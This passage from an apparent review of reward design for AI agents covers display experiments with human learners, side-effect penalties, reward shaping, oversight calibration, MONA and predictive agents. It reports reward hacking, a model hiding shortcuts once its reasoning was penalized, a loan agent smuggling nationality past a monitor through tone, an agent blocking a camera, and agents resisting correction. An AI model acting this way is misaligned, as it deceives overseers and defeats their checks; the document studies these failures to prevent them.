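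Students with ten lights made clearly more long-term choices than students with five or two. The group with five lights was the only one that didn't choose the long-term robot reliably more than half the time. The ten-light group's advantage over students with no lights was smaller and not statistically significant ($p = 0.06$), which surprised Zaval and Gureckis because earlier studies had found a benefit. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that a full display beats a coarse one than that it beats no display. The comparison is harder to interpret because Zaval and Gureckis excluded 12 students who had pressed the same button on more than 95% of trials, a rule that would also remove anyone who found the best strategy almost immediately.

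The five lights stood in a circle, and the active light went round twice as the state rose from lowest to highest, so the same light came on in the worst state and again halfway up. In a second experiment, with 40 students, Zaval and Gureckis compared this display with one where the light went round only once. The average share of long-term choices was almost the same, at 52% for two laps and 54% for one. But with two laps the students split into two groups, and some spent much of their time at the point where the light returned to its start. Zaval and Gureckis think these students were trying to keep the light away from a position they associated with the lowest reward, even though returning there meant the state had improved.

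*Navigating through abstract decision spaces* (Otto, Gureckis and colleagues, 2009) found evidence that people also combine the lights with the changing payoffs to extrapolate to states they haven't reached. Extrapolating helped or hurt depending on how the payoffs were arranged. Even an accurate cue can therefore mislead a learner when the trend seen so far doesn't continue.

Gureckis and Love (2009) also found, in *Learning in noise*, that noisy state cues made it much harder for people to find the best strategy than equally noisy rewards did. This may be because, in the Q-learning update, noise in the reward tends to average out over many trials, while a wrong cue credits the reward to the wrong state and can also supply the wrong estimate of future reward. In some situations noisy rewards even improved performance, because they encouraged people to explore. That makes sense in a task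 where people must accept several low rewards from the better option before its benefit appears.

### Seeing what the other option would have paid

Otto and Love added a different kind of information. They assigned 78 students to three groups of 26. After each choice, one group saw only what they had earned. The second also saw the forgone reward, which is what the other option would have given at that moment. The third saw their earnings and a false forgone reward, which always made the long-term option look 5 points better than the short-term one. The table shows what each group would see, leaving out the noise, when five of the last ten choices were long-term.

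| Group | After a long-term choice | After a short-term choice | Long-term choices | Share of maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgone reward | Earned 45 | Earned 65 | 49% | 67% |
| True forgone reward | Earned 45, missed 65 | Earned 65, missed 45 | 21% | 51% |
| False forgone reward | Earned 45, missed 40 | Earned 65, missed 70 | 90% | 93% |

Showing students the true forgone rewards more than halved the share of long-term choices. Of the students who saw them, 19% tried the long-term option once and never chose it again, while nobody in the other two groups did this. Confusion can't explain the result, because the students shown false forgone rewards had just as many numbers to read and did far better than those shown none.

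To explain the difference, Otto and Love used a model that keeps one estimate, $Q$, for each option and updates both after every choice:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_1\,(e_{\text{chosen}}+1)\,(r_{\text{earned}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})$$

$$Q_{\text{other}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{other}} + \alpha_2\,(e_{\text{other}}+1)\,(r_{\text{missed}} - Q_{\text{other}})$$

Here $e$ is a fading memory of how often the learner has recently chosen each option, so the estimate for an option chosen several times in a row adjusts faster. The model has no separate estimates for different states because these students couldn't see the state. The second update happens only if the learner sees forgone rewards.

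For the participant who switches after a long run of short-term choices, the payoff has climbed to 31 by the fourth long-term choice. If the screen doesn't show forgone rewards, the estimate for the short-term option is still around 30, so the long-term option has a chance to overtake it. If it does, the participant sees that the short-term option would have paid 51. Both estimates then rise together, the short-term one stays ahead, and the participant is likely to switch back.

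When Otto and Love ran the model with the same feedback as the students, its results for the three groups fell in the same order as the students' results. This suggests that the harm doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human temptation. But it is weak evidence about machines in general, because Otto and Love had tuned the model to the students' choices. Even then, the model matched those choices only loosely, with a typical error of 0.23 in the share of long-term choices.

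They also estimated how much weight each student gave to forgone rewards. Students who gave more weight to true forgone rewards made fewer long-term choices (a correlation of −0.48), and students who gave more weight to false ones made more (0.56). But the weights were estimated from those same choices, so these correlations illustrate the model but are not a strong test of it.

The forgone reward told the students almost nothing new, since it was always about 20 points above or below what they had just earned. Its effect was to repeat the immediate advantage of the short-term option on every trial while leaving out the 70 points that it costs later. The lights gave the learner a way to connect a choice with its later effect. (This contrast comes from separate experiments, since Otto and Love's screen had no lights.)

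*Delayed reward information is underweighted* points to a similar danger in displays of immediate results. Participants tended to favor options with good immediate feedback. Those who favored them most remembered the immediate feedback better than other participants did, but remembered the delayed feedback no better. This suggests that the immediate numbers influenced their choices too much.

### Choosing what to display

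These findings apply when a designer's reward already favors the right behavior. The students were told to maximize their points, and many could also earn a cash bonus for doing so. The lights helped them find a better way to pursue that goal, so the experiments don't show that a display can give a learner a new one. We also can't tell from the share of long-term choices what a student learned. A student who learned to press the left button would make the same choices as one who learned to keep the light moving to the right, until the buttons changed places.

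Within those limits, the first thing to show is the quantity through which an action has its delayed effect. The disk-clearing agent, which is rewarded daily for free space, could be shown how fast the faulty program's log is growing or the day the disk will fill up. Either would help the agent connect a repair now with more free space later in the week.

A running total of reward is a poor substitute for showing the hidden state. *Effects of emotion on prospection during decision-making* (2014) describes a version of the Mars task with a tank that shows all the oxygen collected so far, and *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* (2024) uses a similar display. The total goes up whichever system the participant chooses, so its level doesn't show how much oxygen the next choice will yield. Both studies used the task to investigate emotion and stress, and didn't test whether such a display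 helps.

The gauge should also be steady, and a given reading should always mean the same thing. The two-lap circle is a reason to avoid gauges that reset, such as a count of log growth that returns to zero at midnight. If the log grows in bursts, a daily average would probably be easier to learn from than a reading that jumps every minute, although it would react more slowly. The designer can also explain the gauge in words to a language-model agent, an advantage Zaval and Gureckis's students didn't have. These experiments don't show how much that would help.

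Finally, the designer should leave out the short-term score unless the agent needs it. Deleting the log frees a lot of space at once, while repairing the program that fills it frees none, so reporting the gigabytes freed after every command would make the repair look useless. Reporting what a deletion would have freed would be worse. If the agent needs the score, the designer can include the later loss with it. In Otto and Love's task, an accurate comparison would show that the short-term option gives 20 more now and 70 less over the next ten choices. They didn't test a display like this, but their false rewards worked by making the long-term option look better, and this display would do that with true numbers.

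## Measuring side effects and penalizing them

The lights in the Mars task helped people because their points already depended on the state that the lights showed. The disk-clearing agent's reward doesn't depend on Friday's billing run, so the designer may have to change the reward to penalize the damage. Since nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, researchers have looked for a general measure of how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, which a designer could subtract from the reward.

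To put a number on an agent's side effects, the designer has to decide what to compare the world with, and how and when to measure the difference.

### What to compare the world with

A penalty that compares the current state with the starting state also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. For example, other programs write files to the server while the disk-clearing agent works, and the penalty would include those changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting state as a baseline for this reason. The agent could also lower its penalty by stopping the other programs.

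*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference as an agent departing from the default course of events for some purpose other than its task. For example, if a person is about to eat a dish of sushi, an agent rewarded for keeping the dish available has a reason to take it away. To avoid this, the paper compares the world with the state it would have reached if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. The default outcome can be a bad one. If a log would have filled the disk anyway, the full disk isn't a side effect of the agent's actions.

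Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* prefers this stepwise comparison because the agent is penalized only once for each action and not at all for inaction. However, it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing at the step when it lands. Designers usually deal with this by using a world model to simulate what follows from the action and from inaction, then comparing the two futures.

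Krakovna and colleagues show that even this can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Suppose an agent must open a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the breakage is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, if the disk-clearing agent had to pause the nightly backup to move some files, it would have no reason to restart the backup. Comparing the outcome with inaction since the start does give it a reason, because the backup would still have been running.

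It isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means, and Krakovna and colleagues leave that choice open. For an agent that types commands, it could mean typing none. Designers can also compare an action with another action instead of with doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action in proportion to its harm rate relative to a reference action, which can come from an existing policy. In medicine, a designer could compare surgery with a less invasive treatment.

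### How to measure the difference

The simplest measure counts differences, such as missing files. But it counts a file the agent moved to another folder much the same as one that nobody can recover.

Relative reachability, an earlier proposal by Krakovna and others, measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. Let $s$ be the actual state and $s'$ the comparison state, and let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps on the quickest route from $s$ to state $i$. In a world without randomness, the penalty is

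$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ \gamma^{N_i(s')} - \gamma^{N_i(s)}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. If there is no route at all, $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ is zero. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a state that is one step away in the comparison world. If the agent has moved a file, so that the state is now three steps away, this state adds $0.99 - 0.97 = 0.02$ to the sum. If the agent has deleted the file and there is no backup, it adds 0.99.

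Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer picks $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal perfectly. With $\varnothing$ standing for inaction, the action changes the agent's prospects for goal $i$ by $d_i = Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)$, and the agent trains on

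$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_n|}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Because of the absolute values, the agent pays for gains in ability as well as losses. A disk-clearing agent that gave itself administrator rights would pay for them if they helped with the auxiliary goals.

The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues adds a bonus instead of subtracting a penalty. It treats the present job as the first of two and rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do the second, unknown job. In a world without randomness, the bonus is

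$$r_{\text{aux}}(s, s') = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next job is to reach state $i$, and $\beta$ is the weight of future jobs. $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the episode and $1-\gamma$ before that. The maximum in the exponent removes the incentive to interfere, because if a job would be impossible by default, its term is zero whatever the agent does. Saving the sushi therefore earns no bonus. In such a world the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, because the agent can't influence the comparison state.

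A designer could show any of these numbers to the agent instead of adding it to the reward or deducting it. Before a deletion, the scaffold could report that the command would make 40 of 1,000 sampled future jobs impossible. A language model might take this into account, but an agent trained only to free up space would have no reason to. If the designer does deduct the number, the agent may still need to see the information the number depends on, as in the machine example.

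A measure of side effects can also miss harm that appears later. A count of broken services on Monday evening would include no damage from the disk-clearing agent, and the episode ends before Friday's crash. A measure based on which future jobs are still possible could register the loss on Monday, because the deletion has already made the billing run impossible. But the measure has to include the billing run among those jobs, and the model used to calculate it has to include the files the run needs.

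### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Not every change to the reward changes what the agent should do. Designers often use reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to speed up learning, and they usually want the best policy to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that guarantees this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

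$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, $\Phi$ could be the free space on the disk, so that the agent gets credit for progress along the way. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted rewards over a run of $T$ steps. On arriving in $s_1$, the agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. On leaving, it pays back $\Phi(s_1)$ one step later, which discounting also reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Every potential in the middle cancels in this way, and only the two ends remain:

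$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task ends, the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero in the final state. If it never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. Either way, the shaping lowers every policy's value from a given starting state $s_0$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

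Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

An impact penalty is meant to change the best policy. If the robot's quickest route goes through the vase, an added reward that preserves the best policy won't stop the robot from breaking it. Suppose a designer sets $\Phi$ to −10 while the vase is broken and to zero otherwise, and resets it to zero at the end of the episode. The robot loses about 10 in reward when the vase breaks, but it gets the full value back by the time the episode ends. A penalty works only if some of that loss remains. In Yu and colleagues' reward for keeping within a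 limit, the middle terms also cancel, but the last term remains and serves as the penalty.

Designers don't always separate the two. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a review of 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen shaped the reward. The reviewers examined eight of those in full, and none used a recognized safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

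### Early results in games and grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal faster by breaking a vase. In another, a box blocked the way, and the agent could push it either to the side or into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. Two more worlds contained coins to collect and boxes that the agent could trap against walls. They used the sushi world to test for interference. The table shows the average number of undesired effects per episode after training.

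| Added reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison with inaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

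Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start saved the vase but didn't help in the box and coin worlds. Moving the box or taking a coin in any way made the starting state unreachable, so the agent lost that reward whatever it did and took the fastest route. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network could handle that world but was less reliable.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in a much larger setting, the game SafeLife. Cells in the game live, die and spread according to simple rules. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells, but not for leaving green cells alone. The side-effect score measures how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been without the agent.

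The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which nobody had designed to protect green cells. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent 1 million steps learning to pursue this goal, then 3.9 million on the real task as the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Some tasks used a longer schedule. The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

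| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

For comparison, Turner and colleagues also trained an agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from the start. It did better than AUP on side effects when the green cells stayed still, because the penalty then measured nearly the same thing as the side effect score. But it consistently earned less reward, and when new cells appeared at random it usually earned none.

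These results leave some doubt about how well AUP would work in other settings. The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. But agents trained with AUP caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty at every number of levels, including when each episode used a new level. It also isn't clear why AUP worked. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave surprisingly poor results, although more goals had helped in earlier tests in smaller worlds.

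### What the penalty is for

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason for penalizing side effects at all. They suppose that the designer has given the agent an imperfect reward and will reveal the true one later. Until then, the agent should earn what it can by its best guess while staying able to pursue whatever the true reward turns out to be. If the chance of a correction at each step is $p$, the best policy before the correction maximizes

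$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The averages cover all the reward functions that might be the true one, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most that the agent could earn from state $s$ under reward $R$. The weight on keeping options open therefore has a meaning. It should be high if the designer expects to correct the agent soon, and low if a correction is a long way off.

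They tested AUP by this standard in two grid worlds, with the correction after ten steps, and scored the agents on 1,000 random candidates for the true reward. The AUP agent beat an ordinary one 78% of the time in a world with a crate, but only 49% of the time in a world where it could bump into a pacing person. They don't know why the results differed. They also didn't prove that AUP solves the problem they define, and they say the choice of comparison state remains "more of an art than a science".

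Their paper also warns that an agent may protect its own options by preventing people from correcting it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related objection that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's options but not other people's. If the disk-clearing agent has no permission to run the billing program, a penalty for losing its own options might not count the loss of the billing files. That paper first limits harm to the person affected, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit.

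### Adjusting the weight during use

AUP gives the designer no way to choose $\lambda$ to meet a safety target, as Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out. They replace the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers $q_i$, which can be smaller models, simple rules or anything else that scores an action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which these scores differ from the scores of a safe default, $a_0$:

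$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|$$

The agent proposes several actions and rates each with its own score, $U$, and the system carries out the one with the highest $U - \lambda_t \Delta$. Somebody then records a loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and the weight changes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

If the target rate $\alpha$ is 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The weight therefore keeps rising while more than one action in 20 does harm. If a large enough weight leads to safe actions, the long-run rate of harm is guaranteed to fall to the target or below. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers held back a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and the rate of violations came close to the target, as it also did in a set of text-based games.

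This method works on an agent already in use and changes neither its observations nor its training reward, but it needs prompt reports of harm. If the billing program doesn't crash until Friday, the weight stays too low all week.

### Penalties of the wrong size

A penalty can also stop the agent from doing its job. When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's final weight in SafeLife from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal, penalizing harmful actions but never a failure to act, and giving credit when the agent follows the rule. Krakovna and colleagues set the weight of their future-task reward to the highest value at which the agent could still complete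 its task.

Penalties can also be too small. Knox recommends checking whether the reward ranks whole outcomes in the right order. If a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 for crashing, driving four stretches and then crashing scores 3 points, while staying parked scores 0. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that allowed this check scored a drive that crashed halfway above staying parked.

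Passing the check doesn't make a reward safe. One of the published rewards gives 1 point for arriving and subtracts 10 for a collision, plus a small penalty for each step. If we ignore the step penalty, the car earns a positive reward on average by driving whenever fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a collision.

### Rewards for a means to an end

Some designers reward progress toward a goal instead of penalizing harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this can go badly wrong, using an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. Even when it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. It then enters an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns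 it to the common state.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer tries to encourage progress by giving a reward of 5 in the intermediate state instead of −1, the full cycle earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step by the true reward, the worst possible result.

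Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this likely. The agent can't often reach the rewarding state, and it can easily stay in or return to a state that is valuable only as a step toward it. They cite the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. A reward function learned from human feedback rewarded the agent for being high on the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. In another experiment, an agent controlling a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving toward its destination and learned to circle it.

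Human feedback can cause this mistake without anyone intending it. People often prefer one course of action to another because of what they expect to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a standard method treats choices between single steps as judgments of immediate reward, it can learn the value of each state instead of the reward, and that value includes everything expected later.

Potential-based shaping avoids the trap because it doesn't reward the agent twice for the same progress. If the designer used the value of each state as the potential $\Phi$, the agent would earn a reward for reaching the top of the ladder but nothing extra for staying there (with $\gamma = 1$).

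### Penalties on what the designer can see

Penalizing visible signs of misconduct may remove only the signs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

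Alexander Turner, who worked on AUP, made a more general argument against rewards computed from what an agent observes. Different states of the world can produce the same camera image. A black image might mean the room is dark or something covers the lens. Even a perfect judge of images couldn't tell which, so an agent that plans far ahead might get the highest score by arranging for good images instead of good results. An agent rewarded for blue pixels, for example, might fill its view with solid blue and keep it there. The argument doesn't apply if the agent can see the whole state of the world.

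Turner no longer endorses this argument, because it assumes that a reward specifies a goal for the agent to pursue. Turner's later view, mentioned in a footnote in Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper, is that rewards are better understood as strengthening whatever computations led to reward during training. The argument is still right about which policy would score highest, but an agent may never learn that policy if it doesn't come across the trick in training. The argument still gives designers a reason to keep the sensors used to compute a penalty out of the agent's reach.

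### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach to the same danger. They use an overseer, such as a person or another model, to judge where each action is likely to lead, and they add that judgment to the action's immediate reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training on an action takes into account all the rewards that come after it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, counts only

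$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. A later payoff can't strengthen an earlier action, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in another.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code scored well on them but poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the agent earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests. The paper repeats this comparison with ten random seeds.

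In the second setting, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent that almost never triggered the monitor (the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1) but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its score.

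The third was a grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and the episode ended if the camera saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent didn't do this, but it performed the intended behavior less consistently when the overseer's forecasts were noisy. Letting it optimize over a few more steps helped, and even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

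The forecast must not depend on what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide each loan from the rewritten application and used that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model detected this signal.

MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as code that returns the answers the tests expect. Agents trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than agents trained the ordinary way, because they have no reason to learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't generally recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they advise better monitoring first, but they think more capable systems may need it.

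If the disk-clearing agent were trained with MONA, an overseer who saw only names, sizes and dates would probably approve Monday's deletion, and the designer couldn't use Friday's crash to lower the reward for that run. The overseer would therefore need to see the hidden state, in this case which programs read each folder, before judging the deletion.

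## Training agents to predict what their actions lead to

The overseer in MONA forecasts where each action is likely to lead. A designer can also train the agent itself to make forecasts, without changing what it observes or how training calculates its reward. The designer hopes that what the agent learns about consequences will influence how it acts.

### An extra training target

An auxiliary prediction task is an extra training target in which the agent predicts future observations or measurements. As *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a designer can add the error on each extra task to the main training objective, with a fixed weight $\lambda_k$:

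$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the agent's neural network, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}$ falls as the agent earns more reward, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the error on the $k$-th extra task. The tasks share at least part of one network, so learning to predict can change how the agent acts. In one of the first uses of the idea, in 1990, Suddarth and Kergosien added extra targets called hints to help networks learn simple logical problems faster.

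The designer of the disk-clearing agent could train the model to predict Friday's error message from the folder listing and Monday's delete command. Someone would still have to wait until Friday and trace the crash to its cause, but wouldn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a crash.

The prediction error doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. An agent that correctly predicts a crash does as well as one that correctly predicts that nothing will break, so a preference for the second outcome has to come from something other than the prediction task.

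### Predicting health, ammunition and kills

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, built an agent that plays the first-person shooting game Doom and chooses its actions entirely from its predictions. In the main test, monsters attack it in a maze scattered with health kits and ammunition. At each step the agent sees the screen and measurements of its ammunition, its health and the number of monsters it has killed. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 525 steps, about a minute of play.

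If $m_t$ is the list of measurements at step $t$, the agent learns to predict how much each one will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps:

$$f_t = \left(m_{t+1} - m_t,\ m_{t+2} - m_t,\ m_{t+4} - m_t,\ \dots,\ m_{t+32} - m_t\right)$$

With three measurements and six delays, that makes 18 numbers. A network $F$ estimates them from the observation $o_t$, a possible action $a$ and the goal $g$, which is a list of 18 weights. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and what actually happened:

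$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \left\| F(o_i, a_i, g_i; \theta) - f_i \right\|^2$$

To act, the agent makes a prediction for every available action and takes the one with the highest weighted total:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\ g^\top F(o_t, a, g; \theta)$$

The network takes the goal as an input because what happens over the next 32 steps depends partly on the agent's actions, which depend on its goal. There is no separate reward. Dosovitskiy and Koltun point out that a reward would be one more measurement to predict.

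In the main test, the researchers weighted ammunition and health at 0.5 each and kills at 1, and counted only predictions for the three longest delays. The predicting agent killed 33.5 monsters per episode. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, trained to maximize the same combination of measurements, killed 5.6 and 1.2. In a much easier task, collecting health kits in a single room, the better of the two algorithms did as well as the predicting agent.

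They then removed parts of the prediction target in a version of the maze with varied wall textures. The table shows the average number of kills.

| Measurements predicted | All six delays | Longest delay only |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition, health and kills | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Kills only | 10.3 | 5.0 |

Agents that predicted ammunition and health as well as kills made more than twice as many kills as agents that predicted only kills. Dosovitskiy and Koltun take this as evidence that several measurements make a better training signal than a single reward. But an agent that predicts only kills also can't consider ammunition or health when choosing an action, so some of the difference may come from the agents' different goals rather than from how much they learned.

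### Changing the goal after training

The designer can change the goal without retraining the agent because the goal is a list of weights. Suppose the agent is choosing between attacking a monster and fetching a health kit. Here are some invented predictions for a single delay, with each measurement scaled to a similar range. For simplicity, they stay the same when the goal changes.

| Action | Ammunition | Health | Kills | Total with weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Total with weights (0, 1, 0) |
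|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −0.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Fetch the kit | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent attacks under the first set of weights and fetches the kit under the second, though its beliefs about the game are the same in both cases.

To test how well this works, Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with fixed weights and two with new random weights in every episode. They then gave all three agents goals they hadn't necessarily trained on.

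| Weights at test time (ammunition, health, kills) | Result | Trained on fixed weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Trained on random weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on random weights from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Final health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| (1, 1, −1) | Final health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The agents trained on random weights did nearly as well as the specialist on the main goal, and much better when the goal was to stay healthy. The specialist had also learned to predict health, but probably only for the kind of play that its one goal produced. In the last row, the goal was to save ammunition and health and avoid killing, and only the agent that had sometimes trained with negative weights did well.

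All three agents also killed fewer monsters when only kills counted. Their predictions reach only 32 steps ahead, less than four seconds of play, so they miss the kills an agent later loses by neglecting its health. Giving weight to health and ammunition probably makes up for this. Rewarding a means to an end helped here, although Marklund and colleagues showed how it can trap an agent.

Ellefsen and Torresen (2019), in *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, reused the prediction network that had trained on weights from −1 to 1. They added a small second network that sets the weights from the current measurements, and evolved it by keeping the best of many random variants. This brought no benefit in the original maze. They then made the monsters twice as tough, started the agent with 10% health and no ammunition, and took off 100 points for dying. With the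 original weights, the agent was now too aggressive and often died. With the evolved weights, it did significantly better, mainly because it collected ammunition before attacking.

Finding those weights took 5,000 episodes of play, compared with about 95,000 for training the original agent. So the agent's knowledge of the game was still useful in the harder version, but its old goal wasn't. The new goal came from a score that Ellefsen and Torresen had defined.

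### Learning from actions the expert didn't take

A language model can predict the consequences of actions the same way it predicts any other text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* to improve on imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Imitation learning shows the model what the expert did in each state, but never what other actions would have led to.

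Their method starts from a set of expert states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$. At each state, it collects several alternative actions $a_i^j$, usually proposed by the model itself, carries them out and records the state $s_i^j$ that follows. The model first trains to predict these results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

IWM stands for implicit world modeling. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually appeared. After one pass through this data, which also includes the results of the expert's own actions, the model switches to ordinary imitation:

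$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

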